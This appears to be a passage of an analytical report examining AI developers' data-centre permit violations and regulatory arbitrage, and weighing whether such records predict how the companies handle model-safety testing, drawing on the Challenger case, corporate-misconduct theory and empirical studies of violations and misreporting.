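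Swartz (2026), in *State fines companies for ‘pop-up’ power plants for data center*, reports that VoltaGrid agreed to pay $11,500 and Serverfarm $31,000 under orders published on 30 September. The companies told regulators they had thought they could assemble the engines as long as they did not connect them to fuel or power systems. Neither answered the newspaper's request for comment. Their explanation is plausible, and assembling an engine pollutes far less than running one, but they already had an application before the regulator and could have asked first.

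The permit that Georgia issued may matter more than the fines. The companies had presented the power plant and the data centre as two small sources of pollution. After a local group, Sustainable Newton, objected, the state treated them as a single source, which brings stricter limits. The permit also prohibits VoltaGrid from running more than 30 of the 33 engines at a time. Sustainable Newton's president, Maurice Carter, said that without public comment the original permit would have been approved in March.

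Swartz names no AI developer as the site's customer, so the case cannot count for or against any of them. It is useful mainly for showing that fines can mislead. Per engine, the penalties come to about $40,000 in Leesburg, $17,000 in Vineland and $1,300 in Covington. Ranking companies by the size of their fines would put Microsoft above DataOne, although Microsoft had a permit and exceeded it in an emergency, while DataOne ran generators for months without a permit.

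### Abilene and the Texas permits

The power plant at OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, went through a lighter form of review. The site is part of Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture that OpenAI, the investor SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle announced in January 2025. Crusoe, the site's developer, built the 360-megawatt gas plant, which has ten turbines. Simon reports that Texas allowed this under minor-source permits. Omaira Garcia, whose house is about 500 yards from the plant, learned of the project only after construction began in the summer of 2024.

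Cleanview now lists plans for about 1,180 megawatts of gas generation at the site, more than three times the original plant. Crusoe has applied for a further permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ). Its reference number in TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* has the prefix "PSD", which marks the federal major-source programme. The stricter review therefore comes after the first plant has been built. Buckheit objected to this order when asked about the expansion in the Texas Tribune's version of the story: "All of this should have been rolled into one permit." Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee now at the watchdog group Public Citizen, said that the speed and obscurity of the smaller permits "feels pretty intentional".

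The permits alone do not show whether Crusoe split the project to avoid review, because that depends on what it planned when it first applied. A developer might start with ten turbines because it needs only ten, then expand when a customer asks for more. Or it might plan the larger plant from the start and apply first for the part that will be approved fastest. In either case the regulator approved the first plant, so this is regulatory arbitrage, not a violation.

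Texas offers this choice to everyone. The University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* describes the state's permits as a ladder. On the lowest rung, emergency diesel engines can qualify under a general rule with no individual public notice or hearing, even if a single site has more than 150 megawatts of them. A standard permit for power plants is higher up, and a company can obtain it within weeks by registering. The public could comment on that permit when the state adopted it in 2007, long before anyone proposed the plants that now use it.

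The difference this makes is clearest in a comparison with Southaven. Inside Climate News reports that Misae Gas Power applied for a permit to install 206 gas generators at a data centre near San Antonio on 23 December and received it 22 days later, on 14 January. The generators have a combined capacity of 519 megawatts, slightly more than that of the 27 trailer-mounted turbines over which the NAACP first sued xAI. The permit allows Misae to emit 133 tons of particulate matter and 10 tons of formaldehyde a year.

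Regulatory arbitrage shows a preference for speed over scrutiny. But if most developers in Texas use the quick permits, using them doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. It would be more informative to know that a company had asked for a full review instead, or had installed better controls than its permit required.

OpenAI did not respond to Simon's requests for comment. Crusoe pointed to new fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements in Abilene, which does not answer the criticism of the permits. The permit papers name Crusoe and a local association, not OpenAI. TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit*, still a draft, would go to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. TCEQ's *Change of Name/Ownership Form* (2025) lists the association's general counsel, who has a Crusoe email address, as the official responsible for its permit. OpenAI probably had little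 say over the first plant, since work on the site began before the partners announced Stargate. It had more opportunity to influence the expansion because, by Cleanview's timeline, it was already a partner when Crusoe ordered 19 more turbines in June 2025.

Google could soon face similar questions about a site it did not design. Crusoe has agreed to sell it Project Goodnight, a data-centre development in the Texas Panhandle. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* reports that amended tax filings add gas turbines and batteries to the plans. Google can still change those plans, so the finished site will be better evidence about Google than Crusoe's proposal is.

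None of the penalties in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia fell on Google or Meta, but this doesn't show that the two have clean records. These cases became known largely through local reporting, and a proper comparison would require searching every state's enforcement files for the names of each company's subsidiaries, landlords and contractors. It would also need to separate findings from claims that have so far only been made in lawsuits. For example, *Microsoft noise lawsuit is latest in legal wave hitting data center operations* (Freedman, 2026) describes such a claim by residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, who say that a low hum from a Microsoft data centre is lowering the value of their homes.

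### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

Anthropic's link to Colossus 1 is the hardest of these cases to judge, because the company had no part in the disputed conduct but knew about it when it signed the deal. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced it would rent all of the site's computing capacity from SpaceX, xAI's parent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts this capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 processors, and assumes Anthropic was using them by June. xAI kept Colossus 2 for its own models, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

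Critics objected to the site's permit history and its water use. E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center* reported that turbines had run there for nearly a year without permits. It also reported that Musk's side had more recently delayed a promised water-recycling plant, so the data centre would go on using Memphis drinking water for cooling. Climate Insiders, a newsletter, reported that two customers, Daniel Gershenson and the company Enduring Planet, had publicly cancelled Anthropic over the lease. The announcement also came during a wider backlash against data centres, which Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*, traced to both real grievances and conspiracy theories.

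Some of the criticism conflates two sites. Climate Insiders mentioned the lease alongside the 27 turbines in the NAACP's lawsuit, but those turbines are in Southaven and power Colossus 2, which Anthropic does not rent. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, which has had a county permit for 15 turbines since July 2025, although the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit. However, Anthropic's rent goes to the company that owns both sites, which was still adding turbines in Southaven when the lease began.

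Joshi says Anthropic answered journalists' questions by pointing to a blog post, which Joshi considers misleading about technology companies' climate footprint. Any explanation from Anthropic of why it accepted this particular site is hard to find.

512 Pixels argued in *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI’s First Memphis Data Center* that little should be expected of Anthropic, which was "merely leasing capacity". The blog said that the site could not move to cleaner energy soon, whoever used its processors, and that even an owner could do little for the environment there except get the water plant back on track.

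That argument is more persuasive about an existing tenant than about a company still deciding whether to sign. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and analysts told Fortune (2026) that the deal had everything to do with its prospectus because it gave SpaceX a prominent AI customer. Anthropic therefore had leverage, and could have asked for a date for the water plant or stronger controls on the turbines in Southaven. Perhaps it did, but a compliance record wouldn't include private negotiations.

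Joshi argues that Colossus is typical of the industry, citing an analyst's database of 184 planned or operating data-centre projects with larger greenhouse gas emissions. If Joshi is right, the lease is less useful for singling Anthropic out, because a developer that avoided Memphis might have ended up somewhere worse. But the comparison covers only greenhouse gases, and a site can emit more carbon than Colossus even if it had every permit it needed from the first day.

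The lease shows that Anthropic was willing to accept a supplier with a disputed record to get a large amount of computing capacity within weeks. This is relevant to safety culture because Anthropic put speed ahead of another consideration. But Anthropic did not break or stretch a rule to get the capacity, and refusing it would not have undone the pollution of 2024 and 2025. The lease provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would skip one of its own safety tests.

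### Who could have refused?

Four roles recur in these cases: the AI developer that wants computing, the cloud company that sells it, the site developer that builds the data centre and the contractor that supplies the power. At Leesburg, Microsoft held the permit and ran the site, so it was solely responsible for the decision to keep the engines running. At other sites, different companies fill these roles, and the permit holder is often not the company whose demand set the schedule.

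The site developer or the power contractor usually holds the permit and bears the legal risk. New Jersey fined DataOne, not Nebius or Microsoft. Georgia fined Serverfarm and VoltaGrid, and its new permit binds both. As a result, AI developers that rent data centers will appear to have better compliance records than those that build their own. A search of the Texas permit files for OpenAI could easily miss the Abilene site, which is called Longhorn Data Center and whose prospective permit holder is a property association.

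Responsibility for schedules is harder to trace. The site developer decides when the generators arrive, and *A Town Hall Too Late* (Pinelands Alliance, 2026) recounts that DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, summed up the Vineland project with the word "fast". But a site developer hurries because a customer is waiting. If Microsoft's deal with Nebius required computing by a date that no permitted power source could meet, Microsoft would share responsibility for the generators even if nobody there knew about them. DataOne would be mostly responsible if it promised an early date to win the business.

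Every company in the chain could have refused something. VoltaGrid could have declined to assemble engines before the permit was issued, though it might have lost the contract. DataOne could have waited for its fuel cells. Nebius and Oracle could make valid permits a condition of taking a site, and an AI developer could demand the same of its cloud company. The developer has the most leverage before it signs, because afterwards its plans depend on the capacity.

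Developers also need to know about unpermitted generators before they can refuse computing powered by them. OpenAI may not have known in 2024 how Crusoe would obtain its permits, but Microsoft has known about the Vineland generators since at least August 2026, when Floodlight asked it for comment. The first phase of the site was due to open later that year. Microsoft did not decide to install the generators, but it does decide whether to accept computing powered by generators without permits.

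The table sorts the cases by what the companies did and how far the AI developer stood from it.

| Case | Kind of conduct | Distance from the AI developer | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leesburg | Emergency, then a choice to run past permit limits | None: Microsoft holds the permit and runs the site | Settled in September 2026 for about $2.5 million |
| Spotsylvania | Equipment failure, which Amazon reported itself | None: Amazon owns the site, but says it had not yet taken over the equipment | Fine of $72,067.80; equipment now in compliance |
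| Mount Pleasant | Alleged noise nuisance | None: Microsoft's own data centre | Lawsuit only, no finding |
| Vineland | Generators run without permits, probably knowingly | Two contracts: DataOne supplies Nebius, which supplies Microsoft | Fine of $1.07 million, which DataOne could appeal |
| Covington | Construction before a permit, on a reading the state rejected | No AI developer named | Settled for $42,500 in total; now has a stricter permit |
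| Abilene | Regulatory arbitrage | OpenAI is a partner; Oracle holds the lease and Crusoe developed the site | Approved by Texas; critics dispute the use of separate permits |
| Colossus 1 lease | Choice of a supplier with a disputed record | One contract: Anthropic rents from SpaceX | County permit since July 2025; the county did not rule on the earlier turbines |

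## Why might rule-breaking spread from one part of a company to another?

Even where a developer powers its own site, as in Southaven and Leesburg, its permit record is evidence about model safety only if some habit, motive or way of reading rules reaches both the department that handles permits and the one that handles model safety. Sociologists and legal scholars have described several ways this could happen, and their work also suggests reasons it might not.

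### The space shuttle's O-rings

In the normalization of deviance, a group gradually comes to accept anomalies, such as unexpected damage, as normal because nothing has gone seriously wrong yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber-like O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets failed, and hot gas burned through the booster's wall.

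NASA had known for years that gas was eroding O-rings on the space shuttle. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) uses more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators to trace how its engineers and managers responded. The engineers had predicted no damage to the joints. When they found some after a flight, they treated it as a sign of danger and analysed it. They then reclassified it as an acceptable risk, set a numerical limit on how much erosion a joint could tolerate, and recommended the next launch. After that shuttle returned safely, the decision became a precedent for flying with damage again. The same thing happened over many launches, and the group gradually accepted more erosion.

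Each decision looked reasonable at the time. Vaughan explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that most flights came back with undamaged boosters, and when there was damage, engineers could usually find a local cause and fix it. They also expected problems, because the shuttle was an unprecedented design that needed repairs after every flight. If a single cause had damaged the boosters on every flight, the damage would have been much harder to explain away.

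Vaughan found that the engineers and managers believed, correctly, that they were following the rules. In July 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, regularly waived it. Vaughan found that a launch constraint at NASA called for an extra review, and that a waiver was a signed document recording an exception after that review. Commission members had thought Mulloy was ignoring a ban on flying. NASA's procedures also required engineers to judge whether the risk that remained before each launch was acceptable, so Vaughan found the words "acceptable risk" on the charts for other shuttle parts as well as the boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, had been astonished to find them on the booster charts.

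On a conference call the evening before the Challenger launch, with 34 people at three sites, the booster contractor's engineers recommended waiting because of the cold. NASA managers found errors in the engineers' charts and challenged them harshly. The contractor's managers then left the call to confer and overruled their own engineers. Everyone followed the usual procedure, which required numerical evidence. The booster group had data from every previous flight but had never plotted temperature against damage. Two investigators did so after the accident and found a clear relationship.

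The official account is harsher than Vaughan's. The Presidential Commission wrote that NASA and its contractor "first failed to recognize it as a problem, then failed to fix it". Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, disliked Vaughan's explanation and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since particular managers chose to overrule the engineers that night, but the finding about the waivers holds regardless of how free those managers were to choose.

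That finding complicates the use of normalization of deviance to link turbine compliance to model safety. If the booster group broke no rules, a list of violations would not have revealed its problem. A model-safety team could drift in the same way without a single recorded violation. It might find a worrying behaviour in a test, judge it tolerable, release the model, and then cite the uneventful release as a reason to accept slightly worse behaviour in the next one.

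In Vaughan's account of NASA, the precedents about booster erosion belonged to the people who worked on the boosters, and she does not describe the habit spreading between departments. Specialised knowledge, distance and the division of labour hid the seriousness of the problem from the rest of the agency, a condition she calls "structural secrecy". Presumably the same barriers stop one unit's bad habits from reaching another. But the whole agency did share assumptions about cost, schedule and procedure. If a developer's site managers and model testers work under similar assumptions, both groups could drift into rule-breaking at the same time without either having learned it from the other.

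In her 1996 book on Challenger, Vaughan predicted another accident at NASA because the pressures on the agency had returned. The shuttle Columbia disintegrated in 2003, and she attributed its loss to the same causes. This suggests that such a pattern can outlast the people who started it, although both accidents happened within one programme.

### How wrongdoing becomes routine

Management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand described in 2003 how wrongdoing becomes normal in an organisation. Aizawa (2019), in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*, divides the process into three parts. In institutionalisation, an act that began with the leadership becomes part of everyday routine, until staff repeat it without deciding to. In rationalisation, they find reasons to justify it. In socialisation, they teach newcomers both the practice and the reasons. Otherwise, the practice would die out as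 people left. Anand told the University of Arkansas, in *Business As Usual*, that people do not set out to be corrupt and that "the behavior creeps up on people".

"Corruption" is too strong a word for a disputed air permit, but the process could apply to any practice that a newcomer would at first question. It is less clear that the process spreads between departments. Aizawa describes the theory as one of group-level corruption, and a follow-up paper, also called *Business as usual*, refers to newcomers entering "corrupt units". A unit's habits could spread when its staff move to other jobs in the company. A chief executive could spread them faster by publicly praising the team that got the turbines running without waiting for a permit.

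Some justifications also apply more widely than others. The argument that a trailer-mounted turbine may stay for 364 days can't justify skipping a model test. "It isn't illegal", "our competitors do it" and "this work is too important to delay" could excuse a missing test as easily as a missing permit. The reason a company gives for a violation can therefore be more informative than the violation itself. xAI began with the 364-day argument, then told an appeals court in October 2026 that the US military relied on Grok. The later argument could excuse haste in almost any department, though lawyers defending a case tend to use every argument they have.

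Some evidence suggests that messages from the top influence managers' decisions. In *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?*, Simpson, Garner and Gibbs (2007) asked company managers what they would do in hypothetical situations. Managers were more willing to go beyond legal requirements when people in the firm agreed on its environmental goals and communicated them consistently. The study covered only hypothetical environmental decisions, so it does not show that a message about one subject changes behaviour in another.

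### Three motives for one violation

In 1984, the regulation scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three explanations for why companies break rules. The "amoral calculator" breaks a rule when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. The "political citizen" normally obeys the law but objects on principle to rules it considers unreasonable. The incompetent organisation means to comply but fails, because its managers misunderstand the rule or nobody is responsible for following it. Each explanation leads to a different forecast about model safety from the same permit violation.

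Suppose a developer runs 27 turbines with a total capacity of 495 megawatts, as xAI did in Southaven, for a year without a permit, and a court later finds one violation per turbine per day. At the 2025 maximum, the fine would be about $1.2 billion. Cleanview estimates that the computing would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion that year. Profit would be lower than revenue, but a company that decides by weighing costs against benefits might well run the turbines even if it were certain to pay the full fine, unless it expected a court to shut the site down.

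A company that breaks rules whenever it expects to gain more than it would lose in penalties would treat model tests the same way. Outsiders seldom learn that a developer has skipped a test, so the expected penalty is small. The company would therefore keep the tests that protect its own income, such as checks for faults that would drive customers away, and drop those that mainly protect other people. If this kind of company breaks the rules on turbines, we can infer that it would also skip some model tests, as long as the incentives are similar.

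Some managers certainly do weigh the costs and benefits of misconduct. Vaughan cites executives in the American electrical equipment industry who knew that fixing prices was illegal, and Ford's written comparison of the cost of redesigning its Pinto car with the value of the lives that a redesign would save. But she also cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Public bodies don't earn profits, so the proportion may be higher among companies. Other research she cites found that managers take fewer risks when more is at stake. A developer whose managers believe that a model could cause a catastrophe might therefore be more careful with models than with turbines, even if nobody there particularly respects rules.

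If the developer runs turbines without permits because it objects to the permit rules on principle, we can infer almost nothing about its models from the violation unless we also know what it thinks of model safety. It may consider safety tests essential or as pointless as permit hearings.

An incompetent developer would make a different kind of mistake with its models. It might lose test results, forget to repeat a test after changing a model, or miss a date for publishing a report, even when this saved no time. Its infrastructure record would predict these mistakes if the company's general management was weak, but not if only the site team was badly run. Serverfarm and VoltaGrid attributed their conduct in Covington to a mistake, saying they had thought they could assemble engines before the permit arrived.

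Incompetence cannot explain xAI's conduct in Southaven, because the company had already received a legal notice about the same practice in Memphis. xAI openly told the state that it needed no permit, which is consistent with being a principled objector. But a company that accepted the aim of clean air and objected only to the procedure would probably have fitted the stronger pollution control to all of its first 27 turbines, and xAI fitted it to only 14. On this evidence, xAI looks more like a calculator, though it was careful to have a legal argument ready.

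### Creative compliance

The legal scholar Doreen McBarnet studied creative compliance, in which a company meets the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), she gives the example of the "orphan subsidiary", which British companies used in the 1980s to keep debts out of their accounts. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries in its accounts, and defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent held more than half of the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent could take exactly half of the shares and appoint half of the directors, while a bank took the other half of each. The parent's directors then received two votes for every one held by the bank's, which gave the parent control of a company that did not legally count as its subsidiary.

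Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with a broader one based on actual control. Companies responded by setting up 50–50 joint ventures and arguing that neither partner was in control. McBarnet concluded that better drafting would not end the practice, because it also depends on the attitude that law is "a material to be worked on". People with this attitude look for gaps, exemptions and exact thresholds, then rearrange their business to fit.

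Air pollution law has exemptions and definitions that companies can use to argue that stricter rules don't apply to them. xAI's defence rested on an exemption for mobile sources and a twelve-month limit. The companies in Covington presented one site as two small sources, which would have avoided the stricter limits for a single large source. McBarnet points out that nobody can say whether such an approach is legal until a court has ruled on it. Even if the court rejects it, the company usually escapes the stigma of having ignored the law.

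A developer could treat its own safety commitments in the same way. If it has promised to run a full set of tests on every new model, it could call its next release an update. If it has promised to repeat the tests whenever it trains a model with four times as much computing power, it could stop at 3.9 times. If it must publish a safety report on the day of release, it could call the release a preview, even while giving millions of people access to the model.

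McBarnet gives some reason to expect this, since she found the same attitude in tax, accounting and company law, and expected it wherever people had the motive and money to resist control. The same lawyers may also advise a developer on both air permits and safety commitments. But McBarnet compared fields of law rather than following individual companies from one field to another. Developers also write their own safety commitments and, unlike statutes, can usually change them, so they have less need to find a convenient interpretation. The nearest equivalent to an orphan subsidiary would be quietly changing a commitment's wording shortly before releasing a model that would have failed the old version.

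The company may also never have meant to keep its commitment. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec observes that US law in several fields reduces the liability of organisations that have internal compliance systems, but finds little evidence that those systems prevent misconduct. Companies therefore have a reason to create them whether or not they work, so a published safety policy is weak evidence that a developer's model team has better habits than its site team.

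### What keeps departments apart

Managers and engineers at NASA agreed about the O-rings for years, although managers were responsible for cost and schedule and engineers for safety. One manager explained to Vaughan, "We are all engineers by training." Both groups had learned from their shared profession to expect compromises between cost and safety.

An AI developer's site managers and model testers do not share a profession. The testers are mostly machine-learning researchers, and many of them care about the opinion of researchers at other companies and at universities, so they should be less likely to pick up a casual attitude to permits from site managers. But by the same reasoning, they may be influenced by the researchers who build the models, who have the same training and often want an earlier release. A developer's treatment of deadlines in its research teams may therefore predict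 its model safety better than its handling of turbines does.

Whether people obey a rule depends on whether they think it protects anyone. A researcher who ignores an expense policy may follow laboratory safety rules carefully. If staff at a developer see air permits as paperwork but model tests as protection, they can violate the permits and still follow the testing rules without feeling inconsistent.

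Some companies separate safety from operations so that the people who judge a risk do not answer to those who gain from taking it. This can keep a site team's habits from spreading to model safety, but it can also leave safety staff out of decisions. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion on the eve of the Challenger launch. NASA also had outside safety panels, but they inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if engineers had already defined it as serious. A separate model-safety team protects the public if it sees test results directly, attends the meeting that approves a release, and can stop that release.

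### A developer that objects to permits but fears its models

A hypothetical developer has a new 200-megawatt site. Its turbines are ready, but the major-source permit will take another year, and by Cleanview's estimate the developer would lose $2 billion to $2.4 billion in revenue by waiting. It has already fitted every turbine with the best pollution control it could buy. Its leaders conclude that getting the permit would require a hearing but wouldn't make the air any cleaner, so they start the turbines without it.

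Six months later, the developer's safety team finds that a new model gives more help with making a dangerous virus than the company's policy allows. No law requires a delay. The leaders believe the model could contribute to many deaths, so they hold it back for three months while the team works on safeguards, even though a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. An outsider relying on the permit record would have expected the company to release the model without waiting for safeguards.

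The leaders have applied one principle in both cases, which is to follow the rules they think protect people. Individuals often reason like this. Meers et al. (2023) studied how people in the UK complied with Covid-19 lockdown restrictions in 2020, and found that those who broke the rules tended to endorse the rules' purpose. These people argued that their conduct was within the spirit of the law, even where they thought it breached the letter. The researchers call this "creative non-compliance", and it is close to the reverse of what McBarnet described.

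The invented developer is still somewhat worrying, because its leaders decided for themselves which rule was pointless, and the one they chose would have cost them $2 billion to follow. They never heard from the residents who would have spoken at the hearing, or learned whether the regulator would have required lower emissions. The same confidence could cause trouble in model safety if an outside evaluator called a model dangerous and the company's own team disagreed. So although the permit record would be a poor guide to how this developer follows its own safety policy, it would be more useful for predicting how the developer treats an outsider who tells it to wait.

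### Telling the explanations apart

A count of violations cannot distinguish between these explanations. The table lists facts that could.

| Explanation | What to look for at power sites | What to look for in model safety |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Staff accept slightly larger departures after each uneventful month, with the paperwork in order | Each release has worse test results than the last, and staff cite the earlier release as a precedent |
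| Wrongdoing as a taught routine | Managers give the same justification at each new site | The chief executive, or staff who have moved from the sites, use that justification for skipped tests |
| Calculator | The company complies once fines or the risk of a shutdown rise | It keeps the tests that protect its revenue and drops others |
| Principled objector | The company states its objection in advance and still controls its pollution | It accepts expensive delays that no law requires |
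| Incompetent organisation | Staff make unrelated errors, some of which cost the company money, and correct them when told | Staff lose results or miss tests even when this saves no time |
| Creative compliance | The company finds a new device when a regulator or court rejects the old one | It relabels a release, or rewords a commitment, just before the commitment would apply |
| Separate departments | Violations rise or fall with changes in site management | Test standards stay the same when site management changes |

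Outsiders can already check some of these facts. They can compare the dates when a published safety policy's wording changed with the release dates of models. Court files and permit applications contain the justifications a company has given at each site. Outsiders usually learn only from employees whether the safety team attended the meeting that approved a release, or which tests were dropped.

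Calculators and principled objectors are hard to tell apart by what they say, because a calculator has an incentive to claim a principle. If a rule that the company says it accepts becomes expensive to follow, an objector will still follow it, but a calculator probably won't. Normalization of deviance is even harder to detect from outside, as the Challenger case suggests, because the people involved are sincere and their documents are complete. To detect it, an assessor would need the test results for a series of models and the limits that the team set before seeing those results.

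## Do companies that break one kind of rule break other kinds?

In several large studies, companies with worse violation records were somewhat more likely to break other kinds of rules. Most of the studies compare pollution, labour or product-safety records with the accuracy of a company's accounts, because accounting failures are well documented. A few compare pollution with worker safety, which is closer to comparing an AI developer's compliance record on turbines with its model testing. None of the studies measures the safety of AI models.

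### Violations and later misreporting

Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017), in *Profiling*, asked whether a US-listed company's past violations predicted later misreporting in its accounts. They collected federal records from 1994 to 2011 on product safety, competition law, the environment and the treatment of workers, and matched them by hand to 12,578 companies. They assigned subsidiaries' violations to the parent company. They found at least one violation in 22,885 firm-years (one company in one year), or 22 per cent of the total.

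Different industries attract different violations, so Kedia and colleagues ranked each firm against others in its own industry. In each of the four categories, a firm with entries on its record scored from 1 to 10 for the year, depending on which tenth of the ranking it fell into, and a firm with none scored 0. They added the four scores for a yearly total of up to 40, then averaged each firm's totals over five years so that a persistent record would count for more than one bad year. This average was zero in more than half of the firm-years they analysed.

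The score only partly measures rule-breaking. For the environmental category, Kedia and colleagues used the EPA's inventory of toxic releases, which lists the quantities released but not whether they broke a limit. They ranked firms by the weight of toxic chemicals released per dollar of sales, so a firm that complied with all its permits could score 10. The product-safety category includes voluntary recalls, and the worker category includes injury rates. All entries in a category also count equally, however serious they were.

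Kedia and colleagues compared these scores with four signs that a company had misreported the following year's accounts: a restatement (a correction of published figures); a restatement that lowered the company's income; action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets; and a shareholder class action. They controlled for each firm's size, age, profitability, debt, growth, share-price volatility, type of auditor and industry, and for the year. In some tests they also controlled for a standard score for the risk of accounting fraud.

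Companies with worse records had more misreporting on all four measures. Kedia and colleagues say in their introduction that a record one standard deviation worse than average was associated with a 12.5 per cent higher likelihood of restatement and a 25 per cent higher likelihood of SEC action. In their detailed results, the 12.5 per cent applies only to restatements that lowered income, and the increase for all restatements was 9.2 per cent. The 25 per cent may also be slightly high, since the coefficient in their fullest model implies about 20 per cent.

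### From relative to absolute risk

These relative increases apply to outcomes that are mostly rare, so the absolute changes are small.

| Outcome | Chance in a year with an average record | Chance with a record one standard deviation worse | Relative increase | Extra cases per 1,000 firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any restatement | 12% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 11 |
| Restatement that lowered income | 0.8% | 0.9% | 12.5% | 1 |
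| SEC action | 0.44% | 0.55% | 25% | about 1 |
| Class action | 0.9% | 1.0% | 11.1% | 1 |

Even if an outcome affected 10 per cent of firms, a 25 per cent increase would raise the chance to only 12.5 per cent, so seven in eight firms with the worse record would still avoid it. An investor with thousands of shareholdings could profit from such a difference, but it is little help in predicting whether any one firm will be affected.

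One standard deviation is a small difference, however, because so many firms score zero. By the paper's coefficients, a company with a very bad record, a five-year average of 20, would have about a 16 per cent chance of having to restate a given year's accounts, compared with 11 per cent for a company that scored zero. Its chance of SEC action would be about 0.85 per cent, roughly double the 0.4 per cent for a company that scored zero. The gap may be wider, because Kedia and colleagues found a steeper relationship among repeat offenders than among sporadic ones.

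Some additional tests weaken the result. When Kedia and colleagues paired firms that had violations with similar firms that had none, the link held for restatements in general and for SEC actions, but not for the other two outcomes. When they used one of two common indices to control for how far a company's rules protect its board from shareholders, the link with class actions was no longer statistically significant.

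In the most important of these tests for AI developers, Kedia and colleagues added the average record of the other firms in each industry to their model. For restatements, the coefficient on a firm's own record fell from 0.133 to 0.041. A record one standard deviation worse would then raise the chance of a restatement from 12 per cent to only about 12.3 per cent. The industry's record was the stronger predictor on all four measures. If AI developers count as one industry, they share the industry's part of the risk, and only the smaller part specific to each firm could help an outsider choose between them.

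### Chief executives who changed firms

A company's record might reflect the person who runs it. In *Culture of weak compliance and financial reporting risk*, an earlier conference version of the paper, Kedia, Rajgopal and Luo (2015) asked whether to blame individuals ("bad apples") or companies ("bad barrels"). A journal version is hard to find.

To separate the company's influence from the chief executive's, the researchers studied 298 chief executives who had worked at more than one company. They gave each executive a baseline rate of misreporting in their model, then tested whether the company's violation record still predicted misreporting. If the record had mattered only because of who was in charge, its effect should have disappeared.

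For SEC actions and class actions, both the executive and the company's record helped predict misreporting. Only the company's record helped predict restatements in general, while only the executive helped predict restatements that lowered income. This suggests that a company's habits can outlast a chief executive, but also that some executives take a tendency to misreport with them when they move.

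This gives some support for looking for a pattern across Elon Musk's companies. But the test shows only that executives differ in how often their companies misreport. It does not show that an executive whose company polluted heavily made the next one pollute too, and it does not cover someone who runs several companies at once.

Kedia and colleagues cite a study of executives' private conduct by Davidson, Dey and Smith. It found that, among 109 chief executives, those with a record of offences such as felonies, traffic violations or domestic violence were more likely to be linked to an SEC enforcement action. Connecting a speeding ticket to accounting misconduct is a greater leap than connecting how a company handles its turbines to how it handles its models, because the ticket has nothing to do with the company. However, an executive is more directly involved in the accounts, which they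 sign off, than in a particular model test, which depends on many other people.

### Other studies of misconduct and accounts

Later data on federal penalties show a similar pattern. Among 48,946 firm-years between 2000 and 2019, companies penalised for something other than a securities offence were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to restate their accounts in the same year, against an average of 8.7 per cent, and 7.5 points more likely to do so in some later year, against an average of 22 per cent. EPA penalties alone had no clear link with restatements in the same year, but companies that received them were 8 points more likely to restate later. EPA penalties are better evidence of environmental rule-breaking than a ranking by toxic releases, because each penalty followed an alleged violation.

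In *Noncompliance with Non-Accounting Securities Regulations and GAAP Violations*, Choi, Young and Zhang studied companies that had broken securities rules unrelated to accounting. These companies restated their accounts more often than similar companies that had kept the rules, but only after the violations began. One of them, Sequenom, had announced that its prenatal test for Down syndrome was nearly 100 per cent accurate. It then emerged that an officer in its research department had falsified test results, and the company later restated three years of accounts. Sequenom is a rare example of misconduct in product testing preceding a failure elsewhere in the company, but Choi and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

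They also give a reason why accounting might be a special case. Accountants depend on information from other departments, so a manager who hides a problem from investors may also give the accountants false figures. A violation in one department can then cause an accounting error even if the departments don't share a culture. Running a turbine without a permit doesn't make tests of an AI model inaccurate in a comparable way.

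In *On dimensions of corporate misbehavior*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, Horne (2018) considered whether one kind of misconduct might replace another. For example, a company that overcharges its customers may reach its profit target without having to falsify its accounts. Horne examined 187 cases of misconduct with penalties of at least $2.2 million and compared the companies' accounts with those of other firms in four ways, using eight measures of misreporting or weak financial controls.

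Most of the significant results linked misconduct to more misreporting, but they varied with how the comparison firms were chosen. There was a link on six of the eight measures with one method and on only three with another. In Horne's main comparison, companies that had cheated customers had fewer SEC actions and reported fewer weaknesses in their financial controls than companies whose misconduct had harmed the wider public. This is some evidence that misconduct against customers does replace misreporting.

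Horne's sample has few environmental cases, so the result may do little to strengthen the case for using environmental records, even though pollution harms the wider public. Environmental cases are scarce because Horne needed to know when each episode of misconduct began and ended, and many environmental settlements do not give those dates. Horne dropped 416 events because they lacked them.

### Environmental and workplace safety rules

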